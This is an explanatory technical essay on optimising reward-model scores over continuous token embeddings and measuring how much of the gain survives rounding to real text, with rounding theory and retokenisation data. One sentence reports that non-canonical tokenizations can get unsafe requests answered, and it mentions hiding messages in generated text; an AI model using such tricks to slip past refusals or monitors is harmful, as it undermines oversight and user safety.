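# How much of a reward gain survives rounding from continuous embeddings to real text

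## What is being rounded, and how is the surviving share of a gain measured?

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single numerical score. It is trained to give higher scores to responses people prefer. Developers use reward models to train language models, and some methods also use them to improve a single response or prompt afterwards. Since a reward model is differentiable, one way to do this is to compute its gradient, shift the input in the direction that raises the score, and repeat. Tokens cannot shift by small amounts, so these methods replace them with continuous vectors, optimise the vectors, and convert the result back into tokens.

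Converting the vectors to text usually loses some of the reward gain. Optimisation may raise the vectors' score from 1 to 5, for example, while the resulting text scores 2. Whether the optimisation was worth running depends on how much of the gain remains in the text. Measuring this takes care because most reward scores have no natural zero, and the tokens selected during optimisation may differ from those in the finished text.

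### Vectors in place of tokens

Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma has about 256,000 (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*). A model stores a vector for each token, called the token embedding, which is typically a few thousand numbers long. These vectors form the embedding table, a matrix $E$ with $K$ rows (one per token) and $d$ columns. The model first looks up a token's row, and every later layer works only on vectors.

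The lookup is also a matrix multiplication. Token $k$ can be written as a one-hot vector, a list of $K$ numbers with a 1 in place $k$ and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by $E$ returns row $k$. The multiplication also works with other lists. A list with 0.7 in one place and 0.3 in another returns a blend of two token embeddings, which the rest of the network will process like any other vector.

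A reward model is usually built like a language model, but its final layer outputs a score instead of predicting the next token. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes it as a function $R(e^1, \dots, e^L)$ of $L$ input vectors, which may or may not be rows of the embedding table. If all of them are rows, $R$ is the ordinary score of a token sequence. $R$ also returns a number for other vectors, but the model was trained only on rows of the table, so that number isn't guaranteed to mean much.

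A gradient measures how fast the output changes when the input moves by a tiny amount in each direction. A token cannot change by a tiny amount, because the vocabulary has nothing between "good" and "great", and tokens with neighbouring ID numbers can be unrelated. The gradient does exist for input vectors, and a computer can calculate it in one backward pass through the network. Relaxation means replacing the choice among discrete tokens with a continuous variable so that this gradient can be used. A soft token is a vector that takes the place of a token embedding in the input.

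### Four objects to optimise

The loosest relaxation treats each position as $d$ free numbers, without reference to the vocabulary. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used such vectors to study models in which an editing technique had overwritten particular facts. They trained a 16-vector prefix to a question to make the edited model return to its original answer. The optimiser can move these vectors anywhere in the embedding space, so they need not match any tokens.

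Weighted averages of token embeddings leave less room. Give every token $k$ a weight $q_k$, with the weights non-negative and summing to 1, and feed in

$$e_{\text{soft}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k E_k .$$

The soft token then stays inside the region that the real embeddings span. When one weight equals 1, the soft token coincides with a real token, so the real tokens are the corners of the space of weights.

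Output logits are the raw scores that a language model produces for every vocabulary entry before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Optimising logits amounts to controlling the weights $q$ from one step further back. The practical difference is the starting point. In Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, as in Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, the optimisation begins from the logits of a response the model has just written, so it begins at fluent text, and both methods add a term that penalises responses the language model finds improbable. (Both also use a straight-through estimator, which evaluates the model on hard tokens but passes the gradient back as if the input had been soft.)

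Finally, hidden states are the vectors that pass between the layers of a model. An optimiser can adjust one, and the remaining layers then turn it into logits. A separate reward model cannot score a hidden state directly, because the state has meaning only within the model that produced it. The method must either use a scorer trained on hidden states or pass the language model's output to the reward model.

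### Ways back to text

Rounding is any procedure that turns the optimised object into actual tokens. With free vectors, the obvious rule is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. But the embedding table only maps tokens to vectors, not the reverse, and *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024) points out that a vector missing from the table has no exact token equivalent. This is a problem for anyone who wants the text, but the paper uses it to protect a company's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's input. System prompts are easy to steal, so its method replaces them with free vectors that make the model behave almost the same way and that a thief cannot turn back into meaningful instructions.

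Weighted averages and logits come with probabilities, so the method can either take the most probable token at each position or sample one. If it samples, the text's reward varies from draw to draw, so a fair measurement averages over several draws.

Rounding a soft token to the nearest token can give a different result from rounding it to the most probable one. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, with token A at 0, token B at 1.0 and token C at 1.1, and the optimiser had reached weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.63, which is nearest to B, although A is the most probable. Several similar tokens can together pull the average towards them even if none of them is the most probable.

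A language model can also rewrite the text, using the optimised object as a guide. In ∇-Reasoner, Wang and colleagues sample only the first token from the optimised logits. If it differs from the original first token, the language model rewrites the rest of the response, and the algorithm keeps the new token only if the new response scores higher. It then repeats the process at the next position. The algorithm never converts most of each optimised sequence into tokens, but uses it to choose the next token.

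For continuous diffusion language models, which generate text as a sequence of vectors, *CoDAR* (2026) treats every rounding procedure as a guess about which tokens $Y$ lie behind the vectors $X$. A rule that handles each position alone, from its own vector $X_i$, leaves more uncertainty than a rule that decodes the whole sequence jointly, and the excess has two parts:

$$\sum_i H(Y_i \mid X_i) - H(Y \mid X) = \text{total correlation} + \text{locality gap},$$

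where $H$ measures remaining uncertainty. The locality gap is information about one token that sits in the vectors of its neighbours. The total correlation is dependence among the tokens that persists even when the procedure uses every vector. If the vectors leave it open whether a sentence mentions New York or Los Angeles, choosing each word separately can produce "New Angeles", and no improvement in the choice of single words will prevent it.

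### Why the text goes through the tokenizer again

Rounding produces a list of token IDs, which could be scored directly, but a user or another program receives a string. A reward model that scores the string has to tokenise it first, and the result may be a different list.

Most tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones, and the shorter ones stay in the vocabulary, so the same text can be cut into tokens in different ways. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives the example of "cat" with its preceding space, which can be one token, a space followed by "cat", or several smaller fragments. The number of possible cuts grows exponentially with the length of the text. The tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, so it always returns the same cut, called the canonical one. Decoding this cut recovers the original text. In the notation of *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical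 Tokenization across Languages* (2026), $\text{decode}(T(x)) = x$ for every string $x$, where $T$ is the tokenizer. Decoding a list of tokens and tokenizing the result returns the original list only if that list was canonical. Models give different probabilities to different cuts of the same string, although ideally their output would depend on the string alone. Researchers have also found unsafe requests that a model refuses in the canonical cut but answers in another.

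Decoding a completion to text and encoding it again usually returns the same tokens. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, tested this on 2,048 completions from each of four language models in three settings. The highest rate of change was for a small Qwen model answering school mathematics problems, where 5.2% of completions had different tokens afterward. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and setting, the rate was below 0.4%, and differing tokens never made up more than 0.08% of all tokens. Mostly the tokenizer merged pieces that the model had emitted separately, such as "T" and "he" into "The". In 65 of the 274 altered stretches, it moved a boundary without changing the number of tokens, as when "H" plus "AVING" became "HAV" plus "ING".

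Results are worse for longer texts and other models. *Look It Up* (2026) reports measurements by Yan and Murawaki, who found that typically fewer than 0.3% of Llama 2 7B's tokens were inconsistent, but 33.6% of its 200-token texts contained at least one inconsistent token. These figures are compatible, since a rate of 0.2% per token would affect about 33% of texts that long.

All these rates describe text sampled in the ordinary way from language models, which are trained overwhelmingly on canonical token sequences. A gradient-driven search over token IDs has no comparable tendency to produce canonical tokenizations, and it may even select non-canonical ones if the reward model happens to score them well. Its mismatch rate could therefore be much higher.

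One remedy is to restrict the search. Baser and colleagues, who also looked for a prefix made of real text, admitted only token sequences that satisfy $\text{tok}(\text{dec}(a)) = a$, meaning that decoding and retokenising them returns the same list. *Look It Up*, a scheme for hiding a message in generated text, checks after each new token that the round trip preserves the length, and resamples if it does not. This check is enough to keep the bits of a message aligned, but it is too weak for a reward, since the "HAVING" example passes it even though two tokens change.

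Joins between segments also need checking, because the scored text sits between a prompt and any markers the chat format adds. Dong and Qin found that encoding two neighbouring segments together merged the "=" at the end of one with the "." or "-" at the start of the next at 19 of 8,564 boundaries. Re-applying a chat template was riskier, and the decoded text stayed the same in only two of six cases they constructed.

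Sometimes the language model and the reward model have different vocabularies. One of the diffusion language models that Tejaswi and colleagues tested has a tokenizer that overlaps by 45% with one reward model's and 55% with another's. During optimisation, they give each token missing from the reward model's vocabulary a zero vector, so any weight the soft token places on it contributes nothing to the reward model's input. The finished string has no such missing tokens, and its reward can be measured only by retokenising it with the reward model's own tokenizer.

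### The surviving share

The relaxed reward is the reward model's score on the continuous object before rounding. The text reward is the same reward model's score on the decoded text after a fresh tokenisation. With the score of the starting text as the baseline, the surviving share is

$$S = \frac{R_{\text{text}} - R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{relaxed}} - R_{\text{start}}} .$$

In the example from the beginning, the starting reward is 1.0, the relaxed reward is 5.0 and the text reward is 2.0. The optimiser gained 4 points on the vectors, and 1 point remains after rounding to text, so the surviving share is 25%.

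Papers more often report how far the text reward rose in per cent of its starting value. Here that would be 100%, from 1.0 to 2.0. Now subtract the same constant from every score the reward model gives. No comparison between any two responses changes, yet the percentage does:

| | Original scores | All scores minus 1 | All scores minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Relaxed object | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
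| Decoded text | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Surviving share | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| "Percentage improvement" of the text | 100% | undefined | 50% |

Such a constant is arbitrary in most reward models, because of how developers train them. The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a human label saying which is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn such labels into scores, the probability that response $y_2$ beats $y_1$ on prompt $x$ is

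$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a probability. Only the difference enters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, spell out the consequence: add any constant $C(x)$ to all scores for a prompt, a different one for every prompt if you like, and the model fits the training data exactly as well as before. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the converse. If a Bradley–Terry score can represent a set of preferences at all, it is unique up to an additive constant. A single score therefore has no probabilistic meaning of its own, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts it in a practical answer on the same subject.

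Developers can set the constant. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero, because they wanted to combine several reward models and could not otherwise compare them. This choice of constant is a convention, and a percentage computed afterwards still depends on it. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "toxic" or "factual", are an exception because their scores have a fixed reference point.

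Differences in reward correspond to predicted preferences. With a gap of 1 point, the higher-scoring response has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 4 points, 98%. For soft tokens these percentages are only formal, because no human ever compared a response with a blend of embeddings. The numerator and denominator of $S$ still have the same units, and both the constant $C(x)$ and any positive rescaling of the reward cancel.

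The distortion appears in published results. With one language model and one reward model, Yuan and colleagues report a relative reward improvement of 83.90% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, where the average rose from −2.36 to −0.38. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they report 74.96%, for a rise from 6.19 to 10.83. AdvBench has the larger percentage even though its gain was 1.98 points and MATH's was 4.64. On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, the average rose from −1.44 to 7.28, a gain of 8.72 points, which would be about 606% by the same calculation. The order of the three percentages reflects the starting averages more than the method.

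Tejaswi and colleagues report one result as a relative improvement of up to 70%, alongside the absolute gain of 0.90. Those two numbers imply a baseline near 1.3. If the reward model's zero were one point lower, the same gain would be 39%. In another of their experiments, the baseline average is 0.00, so the improvement to 1.73 with the new method can't be expressed as a percentage.

### Shares below zero and above one

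If the decoded text scores lower than the starting text, the share is negative. In the running example, a decoded text that scores 0.5 gives a share of −12.5%. A share above 100% means that the text outscores the vectors it came from. This can happen if a language model that rewrites the response adds something good that the optimiser didn't find, or if the reward model scores real tokens more highly than the blends that preceded them.

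The surviving share is informative only when optimisation clearly raised the relaxed reward. If the relaxed reward barely rose, the denominator is small, and noise in the text reward can push the ratio to almost any value. If the relaxed reward fell by 2 and the text reward fell by 1, the formula gives 50%, which looks like a surviving gain even though both rewards fell.

For the same reason, it is better to average the gains over prompts before dividing. For example, one prompt might have a relaxed gain of 0.1 and a text gain of −0.3, a share of −300%, while another has a relaxed gain of 4 and a text gain of 3, a share of 75%. The mean of the shares is −112.5%, even though the texts kept 2.7 of the 4.1 points gained in total, or 66%. $C(x)$ still cancels when the gains are averaged, provided that all the scores come from the same prompts.

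### Where the missing reward went

A share of 25% leaves open whether the rounding was clumsy or whether no text could have done much better. To separate these, let $R^*$ be the reward of the best text that exists under the same constraints, for instance the same length. Then

$$R_{\text{relaxed}} - R_{\text{text}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{relaxed}} - R^*)}_{\text{relaxation gap}} + \underbrace{(R^* - R_{\text{text}})}_{\text{rounding loss}} .$$

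The relaxation gap is reward that the vectors reached and no real text can, so a better rounding procedure cannot reduce it. The rounding loss is reward that some real text would have earned but the procedure missed. The rounding loss is never negative, by definition, but the relaxation gap can be, because an optimiser may stop at vectors that score lower than the best text. When every real token is also a permitted soft token, the best possible soft input scores at least $R^*$, but gradient steps may not find it. Some of the conditions under which the gap closes exactly can be derived mathematically.

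The split depends on $R^*$, which is generally unknown. It can be computed for single-token responses by scoring every token in the vocabulary. Christian and colleagues did this for ten reward models, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". On one small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 4.56, while the lowest-ranked tokens scored below −9. The number of possible responses grows quickly with length. With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are more than 16 billion two-token responses and about $10^{51}$ ten-token responses.

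Anything longer requires a discrete search instead, which tries real texts and keeps the best one it finds, with reward $R_{\text{found}}$. Since $R^*$ is at least that high, the relaxation gap is at most $R_{\text{relaxed}} - R_{\text{found}}$, and the rounding loss is at least $R_{\text{found}} - R_{\text{text}}$. Suppose a search in the running example finds a text that scores 3.5. Then at least 1.5 of the 3 points lost between vectors and text are rounding loss, and at most 1.5 are relaxation gap. A perfect rounding procedure would have kept at least 62.5% of the gain. If the search finds nothing better than 2.0, that is only weak evidence that nothing better exists, because the search may be bad.

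The edited-facts experiment gives a rough idea of such bounds, though it measures a success rate and not a reward. Baser and colleagues restored the original model's top answer for 80.07% of facts outside the training set with free vectors, and for 49.0% with a prefix of real text found by discrete search. If both prefixes worked under the same constraints, the loss that no text could recover is at most 31 points, and it may be far smaller. The comparison is not quite even, because the search for text used two of the four terms in the training objective for the vectors. The experiment does not measure rounding loss, because the researchers searched for the text separately and did not round the vectors.

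Their results also show that adding free vectors does not always raise the score. On Llama 3, a prefix of 16 free vectors recovered 84% of the facts altered by one editing technique, while a prefix of 64 recovered only 58%. A relaxed score is a poor estimate of the highest achievable score because it depends on what one optimiser reached in one run and how well that carried over to new cases.

### What a paper has to report

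To compute the surviving share, a reader needs the starting reward, the relaxed reward and the text reward, all from the same reward model and on the same prompts. Subtracting one model's score from another's can give a meaningless number, because each model's scores may include a different constant $C(x)$.

The starting reward is not obvious for the diffusion language model that Tejaswi and colleagues use, because the model fills in a row of blanks a few tokens at a time and has no starting text to score. The natural substitute is the average score of responses that the model writes without guidance. Their main baseline is instead best-of-N, which samples N responses (four in this case) and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. On the JudgeBench prompts, at a low sampling temperature, the best of four guided responses beat the best of four unguided ones by 1.73 points, while the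 averages over all four were −0.11 with guidance and −0.07 without. Guidance had widened the spread of scores but barely changed the mean. A share calculated from the best of several attempts would mix this effect of selection with the effect of rounding, so the starting text and the decoded text should get the same number of attempts.

Papers most often omit the relaxed reward. Tejaswi and colleagues score only finished completions, which is right for judging their method but doesn't provide the denominator for the surviving share. Yuan and colleagues likewise report rewards only for the baseline's responses and their own decoded ones. Baser and colleagues give both relaxed and textual success rates, but not the rate at which the edited models return the original answers without a prefix.

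If a method optimises a whole soft response and then rounds it, computing the missing relaxed reward takes one forward pass on the final soft input. If a method fixes tokens a few at a time, almost nothing soft remains by the last step, so a single relaxed reward would be of little use. It would be more useful to record the score at each step just before and just after the new tokens are fixed.

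## When does theory guarantee that rounding costs nothing?

Long before language models existed, computer scientists studied rounding in other problems with discrete choices, such as placing warehouses or assigning radio channels. Some of their results give conditions under which rounding cannot lower the score. A reward model that receives averaged embeddings may not meet these conditions, but the same mathematics gives an estimate of how much reward rounding loses.

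### Relaxation and randomised rounding

Suppose a company needs staff who between them speak three languages, a, b and c. One candidate speaks a and b, another b and c, and a third a and c, so the company has to hire two. If it could hire fractions of people, half of each candidate would be enough, because two halves would cover each language, and the total would be 1.5. The integrality gap is the ratio between the best discrete value and the best relaxed value, here 2 to 1.5, or 4/3. It is a property of the problem and the chosen relaxation, so no rounding procedure can remove it.

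The integrality gap for rewards has to be a difference, because their zero is arbitrary and a ratio makes little sense. It is the highest reward that any permitted soft input can reach, minus the reward $R^*$ of the best text. The relaxation gap of a particular run is never larger than this, and it is smaller if the optimiser stops short of the highest reward.

Randomised rounding, which Raghavan and Thompson introduced in the 1980s, treats the fractions as probabilities. The company tosses a coin for each candidate. On average it hires 1.5 people, the same number as in the relaxed solution, but half the time it hires fewer than two and leaves some language uncovered. In *Submodular Function Maximization via the Multilinear Relaxation and Contention Resolution Schemes*, Chekuri, Vondrák and Zenklusen (2011) describe the general pattern, in which rounding each choice independently preserves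 the expected value but typically breaks the constraints.

Text has an advantage here because drawing one token for each position automatically satisfies the most basic constraint, that every position holds exactly one token. Independent draws can still produce a non-canonical sequence, meaning one that the tokeniser would not produce from the same text. The guarantees below cover the reward of the sampled tokens, but not any further change in reward when the text is retokenised.

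### Two relaxations of the same reward

Let $q_i$ be the list of token weights at position $i$, and $R(y_1, \dots, y_L)$ the reward of a text with those tokens. There are two natural ways to extend $R$ from texts to weights. One is to sample a token independently at each position and take the expected reward:

$$F(q) = \sum_{y} R(y_1, \dots, y_L) \prod_{i=1}^{L} q_{i, y_i} .$$

The other is to average the embeddings and score the result once, which gives the relaxed reward of the soft tokens:

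$$G(q) = R\Big(\sum_k q_{1k} E_k, \; \dots, \; \sum_k q_{Lk} E_k\Big) .$$

$F$ is the multilinear extension of $R$. "Multilinear" means that $F$ is linear in the weights of any one position when the others are fixed. Chekuri, Calinescu and Vondrák (2007), in *Maximizing a Submodular Set Function subject to a Matroid Constraint*, worked on choosing sets, where each item is either in or out. *Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms via Polymorphisms* (2015) defines the same kind of expectation for variables with any number of values, which tokens require.

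When every position puts all its weight on one token, $F$ and $G$ both equal the ordinary reward of that text. Otherwise they can differ widely. $F$ is an average over real texts, so it cannot exceed $R^*$, and its integrality gap is zero. $G$ is the score of vectors that may not match any text, so it can exceed $R^*$.

A one-token example shows how bad this can get. Let embeddings be single numbers, with token A at 0 and token B at 1, and let the reward model compute

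$$r(e) = 1 - 4(e - 0.5)^2 .$$

Both tokens score 0, so every text and every average over texts scores 0. The equal-weight average of the two embeddings is 0.5, which scores 1. Gradient ascent on $G$ finds this point easily because the slope at A toward B is 4. The whole gain is relaxation gap, so 0% of it survives rounding.

The same curve shows what can go wrong when a method treats a model as linear in its input embeddings. *Grad2Reward* (2026) does this to divide a judge model's verdict among the tokens of a response. It estimates each token's contribution, relative to an embedding of zero, by multiplying the token's embedding by the gradient at that embedding. For token B in the example, the gradient is −4 and the estimated contribution is −4, but the true contribution is 0. This error comes from neglecting the same curvature, but it has different consequences because *Grad2Reward* uses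 the estimates to train a language model and never rounds.

### Fixing one position at a time

Since $F$ is linear in each position's weights, it can be written as an average over the tokens at position $i$:

$$F(q) = \sum_k q_{ik} \, F(q \text{ with position } i \text{ fixed at token } k) .$$

An average never exceeds its largest term, so at least one token $k$ gives an expected reward no lower than $F(q)$, and fixing position $i$ at the best token cannot lower the expected reward. Repeating this step at every other position leaves a single text with reward at least $F(q)$. Textbooks call this form of sequential rounding the method of conditional expectations.

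The best token in this sense is often not the most probable one. Suppose a text has two positions, AB and BA score 1, and AA and BB score 0. The optimiser has reached weights of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B at both positions, so the expected reward is $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$. Taking the most probable token at each position gives AA, which scores 0. Sampling each position independently gives AA or BB 52% of the time. Sequential rounding first compares the options at position one. The expected reward is 0.4 with A there, because that is the chance that position two is B, and 0.6 with B there. It therefore picks B, then A, and BA scores 1. If the starting text was AA, the surviving share in terms of expected reward is 1/0.48, or 208%.

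This is the smallest case of the "New Angeles" problem from the discussion of decoding. The weights cannot encode the requirement that the two tokens differ, but a procedure that chooses the second token based on the first can still enforce it.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Congruence Decomposition with Neural Block Solvers for Large-Scale PCI Assignment*, assign an identity number to each cell of a 5G network so that interfering cells do not share certain remainders. They split the problem into subproblems in which each cell takes one of $k$ labels, much as each position in a text takes one token. A neural network outputs soft labels, and sequential rounding converts them to real labels that provably do no worse on the objective.

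Their relaxed cost is a quadratic function of the weights, and it equals the expected cost of independent draws because no cell interferes with itself. If cells did interfere with themselves, the formula would include the sum of each cell's squared weights. That sum is 1 when a cell has one real label, but $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ when it is split evenly between two. Spreading the weights would then lower the relaxed cost without lowering the cost of any real assignment. Products between different cells don't cause this problem.

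Bu, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Prevalent Conditions in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization*, strengthen the procedure by dropping the fixed order. At each step they compare every possible choice at every position and make the best one. They prove that, for yes-or-no choices, the final solution is no worse than the relaxed one and no single further change improves it. They also extend the analysis to choices with more options.

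Even so, the result may be far from $R^*$. Suppose AA scores 1, BB scores 2 and the mixed texts score 0, and the optimiser puts a weight of 0.9 on A at both positions. The expected reward is 0.83. Sequential rounding gives AA, which scores 1, and no change at a single position improves on it, although the best text scores 2. Rounding raised the reward from 0.83 to 1, so the shortfall arose earlier, when the optimiser ended up near AA instead of BB. Chekuri and colleagues note that the multilinear extension is in general neither concave nor convex, so gradient ascent on it can stall or settle at such a point.

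For some objectives, rounding can be safe without evaluating the objective at all. A function on sets is submodular if an item adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. *Submodular Functions* (2009), a survey, explains that the value of such a function is convex as weight moves from one item to another, so one of the two ends is at least as good as the middle. *A Sharp Barrier of Consistent Submodular Maximization* (2026) describes a randomised version that picks an end by a weighted coin toss, without evaluating the function. Every outcome respects a limit on the number of items, and the expected value is at least the starting value. There is little reason to expect rewards for text to be submodular, because a word can add nothing alone and a lot next to another word, as the second half of a name does.

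### The condition for averaged embeddings

Methods that feed soft tokens to a reward model optimise $G$, to which the averaging argument does not apply. *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for safe sequential rounding that covers relaxed objectives whether or not they are expectations. For a cost minimised over variables that are each 0 or 1, the condition is entry-wise concavity. This means that if two inputs differ in only one entry, the relaxed cost of any weighted average of the two must be at least the same weighted average of their costs.

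If the cost is concave in one variable with the others held fixed, it is lowest at an end of that variable's interval. Moving the variable from 0.4 to whichever of 0 and 1 gives the lower cost therefore cannot raise the cost. The theorem also handles constraints, by adding a penalty with coefficient $\beta$. Suppose the costs are non-negative, $\beta$ exceeds the highest cost of any valid solution, and the relaxed cost and penalty are both entry-wise concave. If the optimiser has pushed the sum of the relaxed cost and the penalty below $\beta$, sequential rounding then produces a valid solution that costs no more than that sum.

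A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so concave becomes convex. The condition for rewards is that, with all other positions fixed, $R$ is convex in the input vector at position $i$. The theorem is about binary variables, but for tokens the argument needs only one line:

$$R\Big(\dots, \sum_k q_{ik} E_k, \dots\Big) \;\le\; \sum_k q_{ik} \, R(\dots, E_k, \dots) \;\le\; \max_k R(\dots, E_k, \dots) .$$

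The first inequality is the definition of convexity extended to many points, and the second holds, again, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. If this holds at every position, then $G(q) \le F(q) \le R^*$, and soft tokens cannot score higher than the best text. The curve $r(e)$ does not meet this condition because it is concave, with its peak between the tokens.

Convexity is sufficient but not necessary for rounding to lose no reward. With A at 0 and B at 1, the formula $1 - (e_1 + e_2 - 1)^2$ gives AB and BA a score of 1 and AA and BB a score of 0, as in the two-token example. It is concave in each position, so the theorem does not guarantee that rounding will preserve the reward. At equal weights the relaxed reward is 1. Fixing the first position lowers it to 0.75, but fixing the second brings it back to 1, so no reward is lost.

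Wang and colleagues also prove that every objective on binary inputs has a relaxation that meets the condition, namely its multilinear extension. Whether a relaxation meets the condition therefore depends on how it behaves between the discrete points, which its values at those points don't determine. The researchers tested this on the problem of finding the largest group of mutually connected nodes in a graph. Starting from a multilinear objective, they replaced each weight $x$ by $\sin(9\pi x/2)$, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but makes the objective oscillate in between. The average approximation rate, which compares the group found with the largest one, fell from 0.926 to 0.768 on graphs from Twitter and from 0.787 to 0.702 on synthetic graphs.

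Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a reward model, since the objective was a neural network trained on discrete examples. Each problem was a grid of 16 images of two-digit numbers. An edge between neighbouring images cost the product of their numbers, and the task was to choose edges that touch every image at the lowest total cost. The networks had to learn the costs from examples. With ordinary relaxation and sequential rounding, an unrestricted network led to an average cost of 68.52. A network restricted to multilinear form reached 44.55 with the same rounding, and the optimum was 42.69. The unrestricted network gave worse results after rounding even though the researchers had made sure that it predicted the cost of discrete solutions at least as accurately as the restricted one.

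The unrestricted network, which lacks the guarantee, also did well when the optimisation used Gumbel-softmax sampling, which adds random noise to the weights so that the inputs stay closer to discrete choices. It reached 46.91, better than the 49.59 reached by a network restricted to entry-wise concave form. Restricting a network can also make it less accurate. In a circuit-design task, the multilinear network predicted resource use so much less accurately that Wang and colleagues left it out of the comparison, though the entry-wise concave network had the best average rank.

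### Why a reward model need not meet it

Training a reward model does not encourage convexity between tokens, because the loss is computed only on real texts. The rewards the model gives to blends of token embeddings do not affect it.

With most current transformer architectures, a reward model's score can be convex everywhere in a position's vector only if it doesn't depend on that vector. These architectures normalise the last hidden state to a roughly fixed length before the final layer turns it into a score, so the score has an upper limit whatever vectors go in. A function that is convex over a whole vector space and has an upper limit must be constant, because if it rises along any line, it keeps rising at least as fast in that direction.

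For weighted averages, the reward model needs to be convex only in the region that the token embeddings span, which is still possible. A reward model could be designed to be convex, as Wang and colleagues' networks were, but its developer would have to show that it still predicted human preferences well. It is reasonable to assume that an ordinary reward model's score curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

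### What sequential rounding costs

Even where the guarantee holds, rounding can require many evaluations of the reward model. For a response of 100 tokens and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000, trying every token at every position takes 12.8 million evaluations. Bu and colleagues also choose the best position at each step, which would raise this to about 650 million if done naively.

Considering only the 20 most probable tokens at each position reduces the 12.8 million to 2,000. The guarantee then applies to the weights obtained by setting the other tokens' weights to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. This change can itself lower the reward, so the starting value for the guarantee is the reward after the change.

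$F$ also takes more computation, because the sum runs over every possible text. Each expected reward can be estimated by completing the remaining positions at random, say 50 times, but with 20 candidates at each of 100 positions this takes 100,000 reward evaluations. The estimates are also noisy, so the procedure will sometimes pick a token that lowers the true expected reward. Policy-gradient methods can also optimise $F$ from sampled texts.

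Bu and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues avoid most of this computation because their objectives break into small parts. When Qiu and colleagues fix the label of one cell, only its interference with neighbouring cells changes, so they update just those terms. In a transformer, a changed token can affect the hidden states at all later positions. A reward model that processes text from left to right can reuse its computations for the tokens before the change, but it must recompute the rest.

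If $F$ had a formula that was quick to compute, we would not need these repeated evaluations. Because $F$ is multilinear, its derivative with respect to $q_{ik}$ is exactly the value $F$ would take with position $i$ fixed at token $k$. One backward pass would therefore correctly compare every token at every position, although only for the next step. The gradient of $G$ also gives a number for every token at every position, but those numbers are only linear estimates.

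It takes less computation to draw several complete texts from the weights, evaluate each one once, and keep the one with the highest reward. The expected reward is $F(q)$ with one draw, and more draws never lower it. Any single batch may still fall below $F(q)$, and Qiu and colleagues prefer their deterministic procedure because random draws may need many attempts to match the relaxed value.

### Bounding the drop

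*Determinant maximization subject to a partition matroid constraint via stable distributions* (2026) solves a problem in which one vector must be chosen from each of several groups. It first optimises a convenient relaxation, then converts the solution to the multilinear relaxation, and finally rounds by conditional expectations. The same route exists for text. One can optimise the weights $q$ on $G$, keep them, and switch to $F$ for the rounding. Then the loss splits into

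$$G(q) - R(y) = \big[G(q) - F(q)\big] + \big[F(q) - R(y)\big],$$

and exact sequential rounding on $F$ makes the second bracket zero or negative. Any loss has to come from the first bracket, the difference between scoring an average and averaging the scores.

The simplest bound uses the steepest slope of the reward model. A function is Lipschitz with constant $\lambda$ if its output never changes by more than $\lambda$ times the distance its input moves. If rounding moves the vector $e_i$ at each position to the token embedding $E_{y_i}$, then

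$$R(e_1, \dots, e_L) - R(y) \;\le\; \lambda \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert e_i - E_{y_i} \rVert^2} .$$

For the curve $r(e)$, the steepest slope between the tokens is 4 and the distance is 0.5, so the bound is 2, while the actual drop is 1. If each of the $L$ positions moves by the same distance $\rho$, the bound is $\lambda \rho \sqrt{L}$, which is ten times as large for 100 tokens as for one. Choosing the nearest token at each position minimizes the bound, which gives that rule some theoretical justification, although it often fails in practice.

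For transformers, a finite $\lambda$ may not exist. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard self-attention, the operation through which tokens influence each other, has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input vectors. A finite constant does exist when the inputs are weighted averages of embeddings, since these cannot grow without limit, but not when the vectors can be chosen freely.

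Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, give a known bound for one attention head whose $n$ input vectors lie within a ball of radius $r$:

$$\lambda \le \sqrt{3} \, \lVert W_v \rVert \sqrt{\lVert A \rVert^2 r^4 (4n + 1) + n} .$$

Here $W_v$ and $A$ are matrices of learned weights. The bound grows with the square root of the text length and, for large $r$, with the square of the radius. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) measured the local sensitivity and found that it grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$ on real text and as $\sqrt{n}$ on inputs built to be difficult. The slower $n^{1/4}$ growth may not apply to optimised soft tokens, because they are not real text.

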